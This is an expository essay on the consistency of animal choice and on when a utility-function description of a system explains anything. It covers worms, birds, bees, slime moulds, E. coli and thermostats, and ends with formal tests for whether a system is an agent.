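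Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while monkeys chose between bundles of juice. They found neurons that combined the two juices into a single signal that followed the indifference curves. Bundles that a monkey ranked equally produced similar activity even though they contained different amounts of each juice. The correlation does not prove that the monkey uses this signal to choose, but the signal is a candidate for an internal scale of value. AWC showed nothing comparable in the worm, whose choices can be explained without such a scale.

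## Why animals sometimes choose inconsistently

Worms of the species that satisfied GARP when choosing between two foods can prefer odour A to B, B to C, and C to A when offered certain odours. Experimenters have also found honeybees, jays, hummingbirds and starlings whose preference between two foods shifts when the other available options change. These inconsistencies can have different causes, and not all of them are evidence against a stable scale of value. One option may change how an animal senses another. The animal may have been hungrier in one test than in the next. It may judge options against each other instead of separately. Or its inconsistent choices may bring in more food than consistent ones would. A utility function can account for hunger and future food if the observer includes them in the description of the choice, but the other two causes are harder to reconcile with a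 utility function. In several well-known cases, the data do not show which cause is responsible.

### One odour changes the response to another

Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019), in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, had worms choose between every pair of 28 options, which were various doses of seven attractive substances and a plain buffer solution. The 378 pairs took 5,670 dishes. In each dish, they put 100 to 200 worms in the middle and the two options near the edges, with an anaesthetic at each option to stop worms on arrival. After an hour or more, they counted the worms at each option. In over 85% of cases, most worms chose the option that attracted more worms when tested against the buffer, so a single scale of attractiveness predicts most of the worms' choices.

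Transitivity fails for particular doses of three odours, diacetyl, isoamyl alcohol and trimethylthiazole. The worms preferred the thiazole to the alcohol, the alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to the thiazole. To find out why, Iwanir and colleagues spread one odour evenly through the dish and measured the worms' attraction to another. A weak background of diacetyl reduced their attraction to the thiazole, and a moderate one made them avoid it. A background of the thiazole had no effect on their attraction to diacetyl. It had a milder effect on their response to the alcohol, while the alcohol had no effect on their response to the thiazole.

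One-way effects can produce a cycle, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the alcohol on its own has a pull of 6, the thiazole 5 and diacetyl 4, but the thiazole halves the alcohol's pull and diacetyl cuts the thiazole's to 1. Then the alcohol beats diacetyl by 6 to 4, the thiazole beats the alcohol by 5 to 3, and diacetyl beats the thiazole by 4 to 1. If two odours always weakened each other in the same proportion, the one that was stronger on its own would still win and there would be no cycle.

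The same numbers predict what happens when all three odours are present. The alcohol falls to 3 and the thiazole to 1, while diacetyl stays at 4. Adding the thiazole should turn a preference for the alcohol into a preference for diacetyl, even though few worms go to the thiazole. Real worms behaved much as predicted. Without the thiazole, about twice as many chose the alcohol as chose diacetyl. When it was added, about twice as many chose diacetyl as chose the alcohol, and only around 10% chose the thiazole. This reversal violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Diacetyl's share of the worms also rose to above half, which violates regularity.

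Each dish shows the combined choices of many worms, and a group can favor A over B, B over C, and C over A even if every worm has a consistent ranking. Iwanir and colleagues therefore retested the few worms that had picked the thiazole over diacetyl. If those worms consistently preferred the thiazole, they should have picked it again, but most went to diacetyl. The violation of regularity does not need this check, because adding an option could not raise diacetyl's share in any mixture of worms with fixed rankings.

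Much of the effect arises in one pair of sensory neurons called AWA, which respond to both diacetyl and the thiazole, apparently through different receptors. Worms without working AWA neurons avoided the thiazole even when no diacetyl was present. Worms seem to have an underlying aversion to the thiazole, which AWA's response normally outweighs. When diacetyl weakens that response, the worms avoid the thiazole. Mutants that lack the diacetyl receptor stayed attracted to the thiazole whatever the background. Disabling AWC, the neuron that Katzen and colleagues had recorded, made little difference.

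It is less clear why the effect runs only one way, because the thiazole also weakened AWA's response to diacetyl. One possible reason is that worms without AWA were still somewhat attracted to diacetyl, so there may be no underlying aversion to uncover. In any case, how strongly an odour attracts these worms depends on which other odours are present, so they have no fixed scale of value for odours, at least at these doses.

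Cycles like this seem to be uncommon, though it is hard to say how uncommon. The 28 options form 3,276 possible triples, but Iwanir and colleagues tested many of the pairs only a few times. After allowing for noise, they could confidently classify 351 triples, of which 243 contained three different kinds of stimulus. About seven of those 243 (3%) were cycles. The researchers put intransitive cases overall at roughly 10–15%, but warn that this figure depends heavily on the choice of stimuli and the statistical power of the test. The doses may also be unlike any a worm meets in nature. Violations of any strength were more common among triples made up only of odours than among those that included a taste, which makes sense if violations arise when two substances act on the same neurons.

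### Hunger and the starlings

Hunger probably doesn't explain the worms' cycle, since all the worms had gone without food for about an hour. It is a more plausible explanation in experiments that train an animal with food. Unlike a person, a bird can't be told what the options are, so it has to learn about them by eating from them. As Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out, adding an option then changes how much the bird has eaten by the time it chooses.

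Their own experiment with starlings used two main options and two decoys. A bird pecked a coloured key, waited, received units of food, and then waited another 60 seconds before the next trial.

| Option | Food | Delay | Food per second of delay | Food per minute, counting the 60-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reward | 5 units | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick reward | 2 units | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
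| Slow decoy | 5 units | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 unit | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

Starlings respond strongly to the amount of food divided by the delay, so both decoys should look worse than both main options. But over a session, the slow decoy yields twice as much food as the quick reward and four times as much as the small decoy, so a bird that trains with the slow decoy ends up better fed.

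If starlings compare options one attribute at a time, psychologists who study decoys in people would instead expect the slow decoy to make the large reward more attractive. The large reward is at least as good as the slow decoy in both amount and delay, whereas the quick reward is better than the decoy only in delay. By the same reasoning, the small decoy should favour the quick reward.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested this under three conditions. In one, ten birds had no decoys but received extra food that imitated each decoy's effect on how much they ate. They preferred the large reward more strongly when they had eaten less (F = 12.1, p < 0.008). F compares the difference between treatments with the remaining variation, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatments had no effect. In another, six birds had the real decoys, and the experimenters let intake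 vary. These birds ate less with the small decoy and again preferred the large reward more strongly, but the result was marginal (F = 7.4, p = 0.06). In the third, another six birds had the decoys plus extra food that equalised their intake, and the difference disappeared (F = 0.2, p = 0.677).

Six birds are too few to show that decoys have no effect when intake is equal, and the effect that the extra food is supposed to have removed was only marginal. Schuck-Paim and colleagues also compared two-way choices under one decoy with three-way choices under the other. In the birds whose intake varied, they found one violation of regularity (p = 0.049) and one of the constant-ratio rule (p = 0.039). Two results just under 0.05, among several comparisons, would not convince many people by themselves.

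Other details of the experiment are more persuasive, and they make hunger clearly the better explanation for these starlings' choices. When intake varied, the preference for the large reward grew faster over a session with the small decoy than with the slow one (p = 0.006), as expected if hunger was building up. There was no such difference when intake was equal. Within a single treatment, where the birds were equally hungry, adding the decoy to a choice had no detectable effect. The strongest evidence is that the shift was opposite to the one the psychological theories predict, since the birds' preference for the large reward was stronger with the small decoy.

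A hungry bird might favour the large reward because it brings in the most food in the long run, and the extra food matters more when the bird's reserves are low. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suppose that starlings always choose the poorer option some of the time, but do so less often when the loss matters more. They also mention a simpler possibility, that well-fed birds pay less attention. Consistent with this, starlings took longer to start pecking when they had eaten more.

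### Decoys for jays, hummingbirds and honeybees

Schuck-Paim and colleagues also re-examined earlier experiments to see whether hunger could explain the results. In one, the biologist Thomas Waite gave grey jays, which store food, 25 choices between two tubes. For one group, one tube held one raisin and the other held three, all half a metre inside. For the other group, each tube held one raisin at the same depth. Both groups then chose between one raisin 0.3 metres inside a tube and three raisins 0.7 metres inside, where a jay presumably feels less safe. The jays that had seen only single raisins were more willing to go deeper for three.

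Waite interpreted this as comparative valuation, in which the worth of an option depends on what it is compared with. A jay that has been getting two extra raisins for no extra depth might well regard 0.4 metres as a lot of extra depth for them. But the first group had also collected about 62 raisins by then, and the second only about 25. If a jay treats its hoard as reserves, the second group had smaller reserves and so more reason to take risks. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the same 25 choices gave the jays both their standard of comparison and their hoard.

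Melissa Bateson, Susan Healy and Andrew Hurly let rufous hummingbirds choose between artificial flowers. The "target" held 15 microlitres of 40% sugar solution and the "competitor" held 45 microlitres of 30% solution. Adding a decoy with 10 microlitres of 35% solution strengthened the birds' preference for the competitor over the target. Schuck-Paim and colleagues calculate that the birds gained energy at 81.9 joules per second from the target, 92.0 from the competitor and 59.5 from the decoy. The birds chose the decoy about a fifth of the time, so they probably took in less energy when it was there, and hungrier birds might favour the competitor because it supplies energy fastest.

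But the difference in intake may have been small. If a bird spent a fifth of its feeding time on the decoy and split the rest evenly, its average would fall from about 87 to 81.5 joules per second, or 6%. In the starling test without decoys, the two treatments differed by about a quarter. Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim to have shown that hunger was the cause. They say researchers would first have to check the intervals between feeding bouts, among other things.

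Random noise in the birds' valuations could also explain the hummingbird results. The decoy resembles the target, since both are small and fairly concentrated, so with noisy valuations it would take choices mainly from the target and raise the ratio of competitor to target. The decoy is also worse than the target in both volume and concentration, and a decoy like that typically makes the target more popular with human shoppers. A change in the ratio is therefore weak evidence that hummingbirds compare flowers as shoppers compare products.

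Another possible mechanism does not require comparing attributes. *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions* considers a chooser that gathers evidence about its options and rescales its degrees of belief to add up to 1. Under the paper's rule for adding a third option, the chooser divides every belief by 1 plus the third option's value. If two options stand at 0.6 and 0.4 and a third arrives with 0.25, the first two drop to 0.48 and 0.32. The gap between them shrinks from 0.2 to 0.16, so the same amount of noise will reverse their order more often. This could explain a preference that weakens when a decoy arrives, but the hummingbirds' preference for the competitor became stronger.

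It is harder to tell why honeybees choose inconsistently. Sharoni Shafir, Waite and Brian Smith reported in 2002 that both honeybees and grey jays made context-dependent choices, and Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) lists both species, along with hummingbirds, as violating independence. Hunger seems a less natural explanation for a worker bee, which takes most of its nectar back to the hive. But the colony's stores can also change, as can the bee's expectations about which flowers it will find next. Schuck-Paim and colleagues say explicitly that state does not account for every reported inconsistency, and comparative valuation may still explain the bees' choices.

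### When inconsistency brings in more food

An animal may choose inconsistently because of how it perceives its options or because its state changes, but inconsistent choices may also be the best it can make. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows this for an animal that maximises its rate of food gain when options may disappear or reappear. In these conditions, the options available now help predict which will be available soon. The result also requires that some foods take longer to handle than others.

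A small example has the same ingredients. A bird has two minutes left before dark, and wants as much energy as possible.

- A beetle yields 7 units but takes the full two minutes to open.
- A fly yields 5 units and takes one minute. There is only a 20% chance that another fly will be there afterwards.
- A berry yields 4 units and takes one minute. There are always more berries on the bush.

Given a choice between the beetle and the fly, the bird should take the beetle. The beetle yields 7 units, while the fly yields 5 plus a 20% chance of another 5, which averages 6. Between the beetle and the berries, it should eat two berries, which yield 8. Between the fly and the berries, it should take the fly first, then another fly if there is one and a berry if not, for an average of 5 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 9.2. Starting with a berry would average only 8.2. So the best policy is to take the beetle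 over the fly, the fly over the berry, and the berry over the beetle.

The example also violates regularity, because adding berries makes the bird choose the fly over the beetle even though it does not pick a berry first. With only the beetle and the fly available, the bird should never take the fly. If berries are available too, it should take the fly every time, because it no longer risks having nothing to eat in the second minute.

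Hunger plays no part, since the bird has the same reserves and the same two minutes in every case. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, this makes the result more general than earlier work, which relied on changes in the animal's state. Equalising food intake, as in the starling experiment, would not remove the effect, because the effect depends on what the animal expects to find next.

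Some of the earlier models concern the danger of starving. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) show in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* that an option the animal is not currently using can still be valuable as insurance against a run of bad luck. The options in a pair therefore affect what the animal can expect later as well as what it gets now, so an animal following a strategy that maximises fitness can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

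*Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity* (Trimmer, 2013) uses models of state-dependent behaviour to show that the best choices can violate regularity too. This could happen, for example, when an added option serves as insurance. An animal might have a choice between a safe place with little food and a more dangerous place with more. With only these two available, it may have to feed in the dangerous place to build up reserves against starvation. If a third place offers guaranteed food at even greater risk, the animal can go there whenever its reserves run low, so it may be able to feed in the safest place for now.

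These models show that inconsistent choices can be optimal, but not that any real bee or jay chooses inconsistently for this reason. Nature News quotes the behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty, who suggests training animals on foods that disappear and reappear with known probabilities, then testing whether their choices follow the model. She also notes that animals in the wild rarely encounter all their options at once. They usually have to decide whether to eat one item or keep looking, and a rule that works well for that decision might give odd results when an experimenter presents two items side by side. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, similarly argue that selection can favour a rule that sometimes produces bad decisions, because what matters is how well the rule performs overall.

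The economist Herbert Gintis, whom Nature News also quotes, finds nothing anomalous in the 2014 result because there are more than three options. The bird in the example is choosing between plans such as "open the beetle" and "eat a fly, then take what is left". It always takes the plan with the highest expected energy yield, so a utility function over plans fits its behaviour. The choices look inconsistent only if the observer records "fly" and leaves out the berries. The bird's behaviour is therefore consistent with utility maximisation, but the ordinary way of testing for it is inadequate. An experimenter who finds a cycle among three foods can't conclude that the animal has no stable scale of value without knowing what it expects to happen next.

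### Gambling on food

Biologists have tested the link between reserves and choice most directly by offering animals a choice between reliable and variable food. Suppose a small bird needs 10 units of energy to survive the night. One feeding site always provides 8, while another provides 4 or 12 with equal chances. Both sites average 8, but the bird can survive only if it chooses the variable one, where it has an even chance. If one site instead always provides 12 and the other provides 8 or 16 with equal chances, the bird should choose the reliable one. Under this energy-budget rule, an animal should choose the variable option only when the average amount of food would leave it short of what it needs.

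A single utility function, with a value of 1 for surviving the night and 0 for starving, accounts for both of the bird's choices. The rule applies expected utility to the bird's reserves at nightfall instead of to the food itself. An observer who did not know about the threshold might think the bird had no consistent attitude to risk.

The rule is more complicated if the bird can also breed. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) gives an example in which survival is worth 5 and survival with immediate reproduction is worth 7. If survival takes 10 units of energy and breeding takes 14, a reliable 12 units is worth 5. An even chance of 10 or 14 is worth 6, since the bird survives either way and may breed. An even chance of 8 or 16 is worth only 3.5, because the bird dies half the time. The moderate gamble is best, which a rule with a single threshold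 would miss.

The evidence for the energy-budget rule is mixed. Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed the experiments in 1996 and found that animals almost always preferred variable delays to fixed ones, but mostly avoided variable amounts or were indifferent to them. Since then, researchers have seen rats, pigeons, great apes and several kinds of monkey prefer variable amounts. Under the rule, only animals running short of energy should do this. Hunger or thirst does affect risk-taking in mice and humans, but so do the size of the reward and the time between trials. Among Siberian jays, breeding birds preferred the more variable option and unrelated subordinates the less variable one. Rhesus macaques have repeatedly sought risk in the laboratory but avoid it when foraging.

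Some reports of risk-taking do not bear on whether animals prefer variable rewards. In one experiment, wolves chose a gamble between their favourite food and a stone over a guaranteed pellet of dry food. Houston and Rosenström argue that the wolves may simply have liked the better food enough to risk getting the stone. They conclude that the evidence does not yet support any simple general account of risky foraging, whether based on mechanisms or on evolutionary advantage. The energy-budget rule therefore shows convincingly why need could reverse an animal's choices, but it would be a mistake to assume that it explains every reversal.

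### Flies, mice and hungry marmosets

Many animals choose consistently, at least between pairs of options. Katzen and colleagues list primates, birds, fish, bees and flies among those that have shown transitivity. With three options, however, an animal choosing at random would also appear transitive 75% of the time. Three options make three pairs, so there are eight equally likely sets of choices, and only two of them are cycles.

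Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, gave male flies a choice between females from ten inbred lines, in all 45 pairings. The males' preferences were transitive in 95% of the sets of three lines, and a repeat of the experiment gave the same figure. An unrelated strain of males reached 99% and ranked the females similarly. Males in the dark, or lacking part of their sense of taste and smell, were no less consistent.

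Each male chose only once, so the ranking describes the population rather than any individual. The agreement between strains makes it unlikely that the ranking hides many conflicting individual ones. But the females also influenced the outcome, because some lines accepted males more quickly than others. A fixed order of willingness among females would produce a transitive result even if the males had no preferences. Correcting statistically for willingness lowered the figure to 88%. Arbuthnott and colleagues also offered males pairs of decapitated females, which could not respond. The males tended to spend more time near the usual favourite in four of five pairings, so they do seem to have preferences of their own.

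The males' transitivity is well established, but the title's other claim, that their choices are adaptive, has weaker support. Popular females produced more offspring only when the analysis left out one line that was highly fertile but unattractive. The correction for willingness removed the relationship altogether.

Mice passed a broader set of tests. Rivalan, Winter and Nachev (2017), in *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, housed mice in a cage with four computer-controlled water dispensers and recorded hundreds of visits per mouse each night. The dispensers differed either in how much water they gave (6 to 22 microlitres) or in how likely they were to give any (20% to 80%). The 15 mice showed no violations of transitivity, independence or regularity. Rivalan and colleagues conclude that consistency is the norm when researchers properly control the animal's physical state and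 what it knows.

The experiment does not quite show that, because it also made the choices easier. The dispensers differed in only one respect at a time, and a mouse that simply prefers more water will rank them consistently. The starlings, by contrast, had to weigh amount against delay, the jays amount against depth, and the hummingbirds volume against concentration. Rivalan and colleagues observe that, with one exception, researchers had found violations only when options differed in more than one respect. The mice may have been consistent because they had no trade-off to make.

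Hunger can also make an animal's choices more consistent. Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, offered six marmosets every pairing of five foods, twice in each of three states of hunger. Cycles made up 15.8% of the triples when the monkeys were sated, 15.4% in an intermediate state, and 5.4% when they were hungry. The hungry monkeys' rate was close to the 4% that an earlier study had found in people. Random choice would give 25%, so the sated monkeys were closer to random choice than to perfect consistency.

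Most of these cycles are probably noise. Monkeys offered the same pair of foods a second time changed their choice in 43% of pairs when sated and 30% when hungry. Yamada found no significant change in which foods each monkey liked best, although the scores in different states of hunger were only moderately correlated. A monkey would behave this way if its ranking were stable but it followed that ranking less carefully when full. The starling model predicts the same pattern, since a poor choice does less harm to a well-fed animal. In an earlier study that Yamada cites, most but not all honeybees were transitive on average.

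### What an appeal to state must predict

The starling and marmoset experiments show that researchers can misread an animal's choices if they ignore its hunger. But hunger can also be used too easily to explain away inconsistent choices. Schuck-Paim and colleagues found that hungry starlings favour the larger, later reward, yet they cite other experiments in which hunger made animals favour the smaller, quicker one. They explain that theory allows either result, depending on the details of the problem. A defender of consistent choice could therefore attribute a shift in either direction to hunger. Other changes could be used in the same way. An animal may need a different nutrient after an hour of eating one food, or it may have learned something about which foods are coming. If a defender can appeal to any unmeasured state, no set of choices could count against the theory.

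Schuck-Paim and colleagues avoided this problem with the starlings by manipulating intake directly. The same difference in food produced the shift without decoys, and equalising it made the shift disappear. Either test could have contradicted their explanation. Their accounts of the jays and hummingbirds came after the results and have not passed comparable tests in the same paper, so they justify better experiments but don't establish that the birds are consistent. The models of vanishing food need the same kind of test. An experimenter can set the probabilities in advance, calculate which cycle should appear, and check whether the animals show it.

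An even easier way to explain away an inconsistency is to redescribe the options, as with the apples labelled by the day of the week. *Intransitive Choices* (1996) reports the argument that this could remove many violations of transitivity. The worms' cycle, for example, disappears if "thiazole near diacetyl" and "thiazole near alcohol" count as different options. But if what is nearby always counts as part of an option, no option appears in more than one pair, and no series of choices between pairs could violate transitivity.

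## Bacteria, slime moulds and thermostats: when a utility description explains something

An observer who may describe the options in any way at all can present every system as a utility maximiser. Suppose that after a history of inputs h, a system takes the action a(h). Define its utility function as

u(h, a) = 1 if a = a(h), and 0 for any other action

According to the triviality objection, it is empty to say that an animal or a machine maximises utility, because nothing could fail to do so. Any system maximises a function that gives the highest number to whatever the system does. A starling maximises such a function, and so do a clock and a falling stone.

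Some theorists welcome the construction because it puts every system into the same form, which they hope will let them apply general theorems and compare people with machines. But nobody can fill in the 1s and 0s without already knowing what the system will do, so the function can't help anyone predict it. A utility model is informative only if the system could have behaved in a way that the model rules out.

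### What gives a utility function content

One remedy is to restrict what utility may depend on. Suppose an experimenter offers an animal every pair of ten foods, once each, and assumes that the utility of a food depends only on the food itself. The 45 pairs allow 2⁴⁵ sets of choices, or about 35 trillion. Only 3,628,800 of them fit a ranking, one for each order of the ten foods, so random choices would fit a ranking about one time in ten million. If the utility of a food may also depend on the food it is paired with, all 35 trillion sets fit some utility function.

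An observer could still pick the restriction after seeing the data. To guard against this, the observer can predict choices that weren't used in the fit. If a bird takes mealworms over crickets and crickets over seeds, a ranking predicts that it will take mealworms over seeds. A function of 1s and 0s built from the same two choices doesn't predict the third. The monkeys' indifference curves for juice passed a much harder version of this test.

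Even a utility function that predicts well may be unnecessary. If we say that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground, we can predict that it will go down. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give us the path directly. So besides predicting well, a utility function has to either predict more than the best description without one or be simpler.

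### How a bacterium finds food

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has asked whether the bacterium *E. coli* is an agent, and whether it has a model of the world, a utility function or some other kind of goal. *E. coli* is a good test case because biologists know its working parts in detail.

Bacteria gather around a thin tube of meat extract and swim away from one filled with acid. Tomasik (2017), in *Cognitive Abilities of Unicellular Organisms*, quotes the biologist Dennis Bray's explanation. *E. coli* can detect about fifty chemicals, some of them at less than one part in ten million, but it cannot steer directly towards the source. It alternates between two kinds of movement, and a chemical circuit controls the switching.

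1. **Run.** The cell's flagella, the long filaments that drive it, turn together as a bundle, and the cell swims roughly straight for about a second.
2. **Tumble.** Some of the flagella reverse and the bundle comes apart. The cell turns on the spot and then sets off in a more or less random direction.
3. **Sensing.** Inside the cell, an enzyme attaches phosphate to a messenger protein, which makes the flagella reverse. When an attractive chemical binds to receptors on the surface, the enzyme becomes less active, so the cell tumbles less often and its runs last longer.
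4. **Adaptation.** Over the next few seconds, the cell adds small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors. These bring the enzyme back to its usual activity even though the attractant is still there. If the concentration falls, the cell removes tags.

Adaptation gives the cell a short memory, because the tags reflect the concentration a few seconds ago while binding reflects the concentration now. By one estimate that Tomasik cites, the cell compares the last second with the previous three. Suppose the concentration is 10 for three seconds and then rises to 13. The difference is 3, so the cell keeps going. If the concentration stays at 13, the difference returns to 0 after three seconds, and the cell tumbles at its usual rate. The cell gets to the food only by prolonging runs that happen to take it there, without ever detecting which direction the food is in.

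To describe this with a utility function, we can give each place in the dish a number that rises with attractants and falls with repellents. The number depends only on the chemistry of the place, so we can predict that if we move the tube, the bacteria should gather at its new position. The function could also save work, since one scale would cover some fifty chemicals, provided that their relative weights stay the same in new mixtures.

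However, a biologist can predict a single cell's movements much better from the circuit than from the utility function. If we stir an attractant evenly through the dish, no place is better than any other, so the utility function gives no reason to expect behaviour to change. But the circuit implies that the cells will almost stop tumbling for a while and then return to normal. A maximiser with a map of the dish would cross a poor stretch to reach a richer source beyond it, but *E. coli* tends to turn back because its only record of the world is the last few seconds of attractant concentration.

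A reasonable answer to Wentworth is that a utility function summarises where the bacteria end up, although nothing in the cell stores a value for each place. The circuit produces orderly choices without stored values, as the worm's graded reflex does.

Sceptics are right that moving up a gradient is not in itself evidence of a goal. Some see no qualitative difference between a bacterium swimming towards sugar and a vapour bubble in boiling water, which we could describe as maximising its volume. They also note how readily people treat the weather, or a printer, as an agent. But the description of the bubble fails when we test it on a new case. In a pan that is hot only at the bottom, bubbles rise into cooler water and collapse, whereas a volume maximiser would have stayed at the bottom. Pressure, temperature and density explain both the growth and the collapse.

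### A slime mould choosing between food and light

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with millions of nuclei and no neurons. It can spread over more than 900 square centimetres. Light damages it, so experimenters can make it trade off food against safety.

Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, offered slime moulds patches of food that differed in quality and in exposure to light. The moulds' preferences were transitive, but adding a decoy changed them. Yong gives the figures in *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*. At first, the moulds chose a dark patch with 3% oatmeal about as often as a brightly lit patch with 5%. When Latty and Beekman added the decoy, a dark patch with only 1% oatmeal, few moulds chose it, but about 80% now chose the 3% patch and about 20% the 5% patch.

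Adding an option raised the 3% patch's share from about half to about 80%. This violates regularity as well as independence of irrelevant alternatives, so noise around fixed values cannot explain the shift. The added patch is clearly worse than the 3% one but beats the 5% one on darkness, and decoys like this usually shift human shoppers' choices in the same way.

*Brainless but Multi-Headed* (Beekman and Latty, 2015) concludes that comparative valuation does not require neurons. Hunger could be a confound, as it was with the starlings. According to Scientific American, the shift occurred in starved moulds. A mould typically touches all the food before choosing, so the decoy may have provided a little extra to eat, and a less hungry mould might be less willing to risk the light. An experimenter could test this by giving moulds the same extra food without a decoy and seeing whether they still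 choose the two patches equally often.

 

The rate at which the mould trades food for safety also seems to vary. Beekman and Latty report that in another experiment, food in the light had to be five times as concentrated as food in the dark before the mould would forage there. At that ratio, the mould should have preferred 3% food in the dark to 5% food in the light even without a decoy. A utility function fitted to one experiment would therefore not have predicted the result of the other.

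The mould's body suggests how it could compare options without a brain. Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, describes it as a connected mass of tiny units that expand and contract rhythmically. Food speeds up the rhythm nearby and softens the cell, so protoplasm flows in. Light stiffens the cell and restricts the flow. Neighbouring units synchronise their rhythms, which spreads the effect. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* treats positive feedback as the key rule of thumb in collective decisions. Such feedback can turn a small early difference into a large one, so a decoy that favours one side only slightly might be enough to change the choice.

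Other experiments compare the mould's behaviour with explicit rules. In *Decision-making without a brain* (2016), Reid, MacDonald and colleagues let moulds explore two arms with different distributions of food patches, and noted when they abandoned one arm for the other. According to the New Jersey Institute of Technology, the moulds tended to exploit each arm in proportion to the reward it had yielded so far. A strict maximiser would commit to the arm it estimated to be better. In *Decision-making in light-trapped slime molds involves active mechanical processes* (2025), moulds escaped from traps made of blue light along the longest axis, whatever the trap's shape. This geometric rule predicts the direction of escape without reference to what the mould gains.

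A goal explains the mould's diet better. Experimenters confined each mould to one of 35 diets to find the best balance of nutrients. When moulds could choose, they spread themselves over a combination of foods that gave them their ideal ratio of protein to carbohydrate. That ratio came from moulds that had no choice of food, so it predicts new behaviour. The mould has a goal that helps us predict what it eats, but no fixed scale of value that covers both food and light.

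### The thermostat and the intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes the physical stance, in which we predict a system from its construction and the laws of physics, from the intentional stance, in which we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Dennett considers an amoeba that always heads for the nutrient-rich end of a dish. He sees no need to settle whether it is seeking or only "seeking", because we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an intentional system either way. For the same reason, he would not ask whether the mould really has goals.

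The case for this view is strongest where the physical description is unmanageable. Orseau and colleagues cite the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network only reacts to the current position, and a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. "It wants to win" is far shorter, and an opponent can learn a great deal from it.

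Dennett calls the thermostat the simplest artefact that can support the intentional stance. We can describe it as switching on the heating below 20 degrees or as aiming to keep the room near 20 degrees. A utility function that falls as the temperature moves away from 20 is suitably restricted. Both this function and the switching rule correctly predict that the heating will run longer if someone opens a window, and the rule is just as short.

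Unlike the other two, the thermostat has nothing to trade off, because it measures one quantity and controls one switch. A utility function for *E. coli* summarises its responses to dozens of chemicals, and one for the mould would have to weigh food against light. We learn less from a utility function for the thermostat, even though the thermostat is more consistent than the mould. Dennett draws another distinction, which is that the amoeba seeks its own good rather than a human user's. This may matter for ethics, but it does not make a utility function better at predicting what the amoeba does.

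### Calculating whether something is an agent

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a direct mapping from inputs to actions, and an "agent" by a goal that its actions mostly serve. An observer starts with equal confidence in the two kinds of description and then applies Bayes' rule:

probability of agent = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agents under consideration, and D is the same average for devices. If A is 0.02 and D is 0.01, the probability that the system is an agent is 2/3.

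In the general version, a device description n bits long gets a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and goals can get weights in the same way. The function of 1s and 0s then has no advantage over the device description, because writing the function down requires including the system's whole rule of behaviour.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four balloons. A device's move depended on its last move and on what was in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion different devices. An agent had one of the four balloons as its goal and sometimes made mistakes.

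| Path of the triangle | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

A short rule, or device description, explains the wall-following triangle's path better than a desire to avoid walls does. A triangle that took an inefficient path to a balloon still counts as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach. Whether a triangle counts as an agent also depends on which descriptions the observer includes. For example, when the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the device description explained its path better until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change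 goals.

They discuss the thermostat only informally, placing it on a "knife edge" because describing it by a goal is about as simple as describing it by a rule. If the two descriptions fit equally well and have the same length, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 1/2. If the goal takes three more bits to state than the rule, it gets an eighth of the rule's weight and the probability drops to 1/9.

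### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, find two faults in this approach. First, a system with a single yes-or-no decision has so few possible behaviours that no goal could shorten the description. Second, the calculation considers only what a system actually does, so it could wrongly classify a rock as an agent because the rock happens to fit a pipe exactly and stop the water.

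They propose instead that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock would not change its behaviour if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent by this definition. In their example of an agent, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it will switch to going left.

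A thermostat on its own fails this test, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most reinforcement learners, whose training process is an agent but whose trained policy, once frozen, generally is not.

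The same reasoning applies to *E. coli*. If the sugar it prefers became poisonous, a cell would probably keep swimming towards it, but over many generations mutants that avoided the sugar would spread. No comparable process shapes bubbles, which is a better reply to the sceptics than anything about how bacteria move. But the goal that explains the adaptation is reproduction, so we have found something closer to fitness than to a utility function over chemicals.

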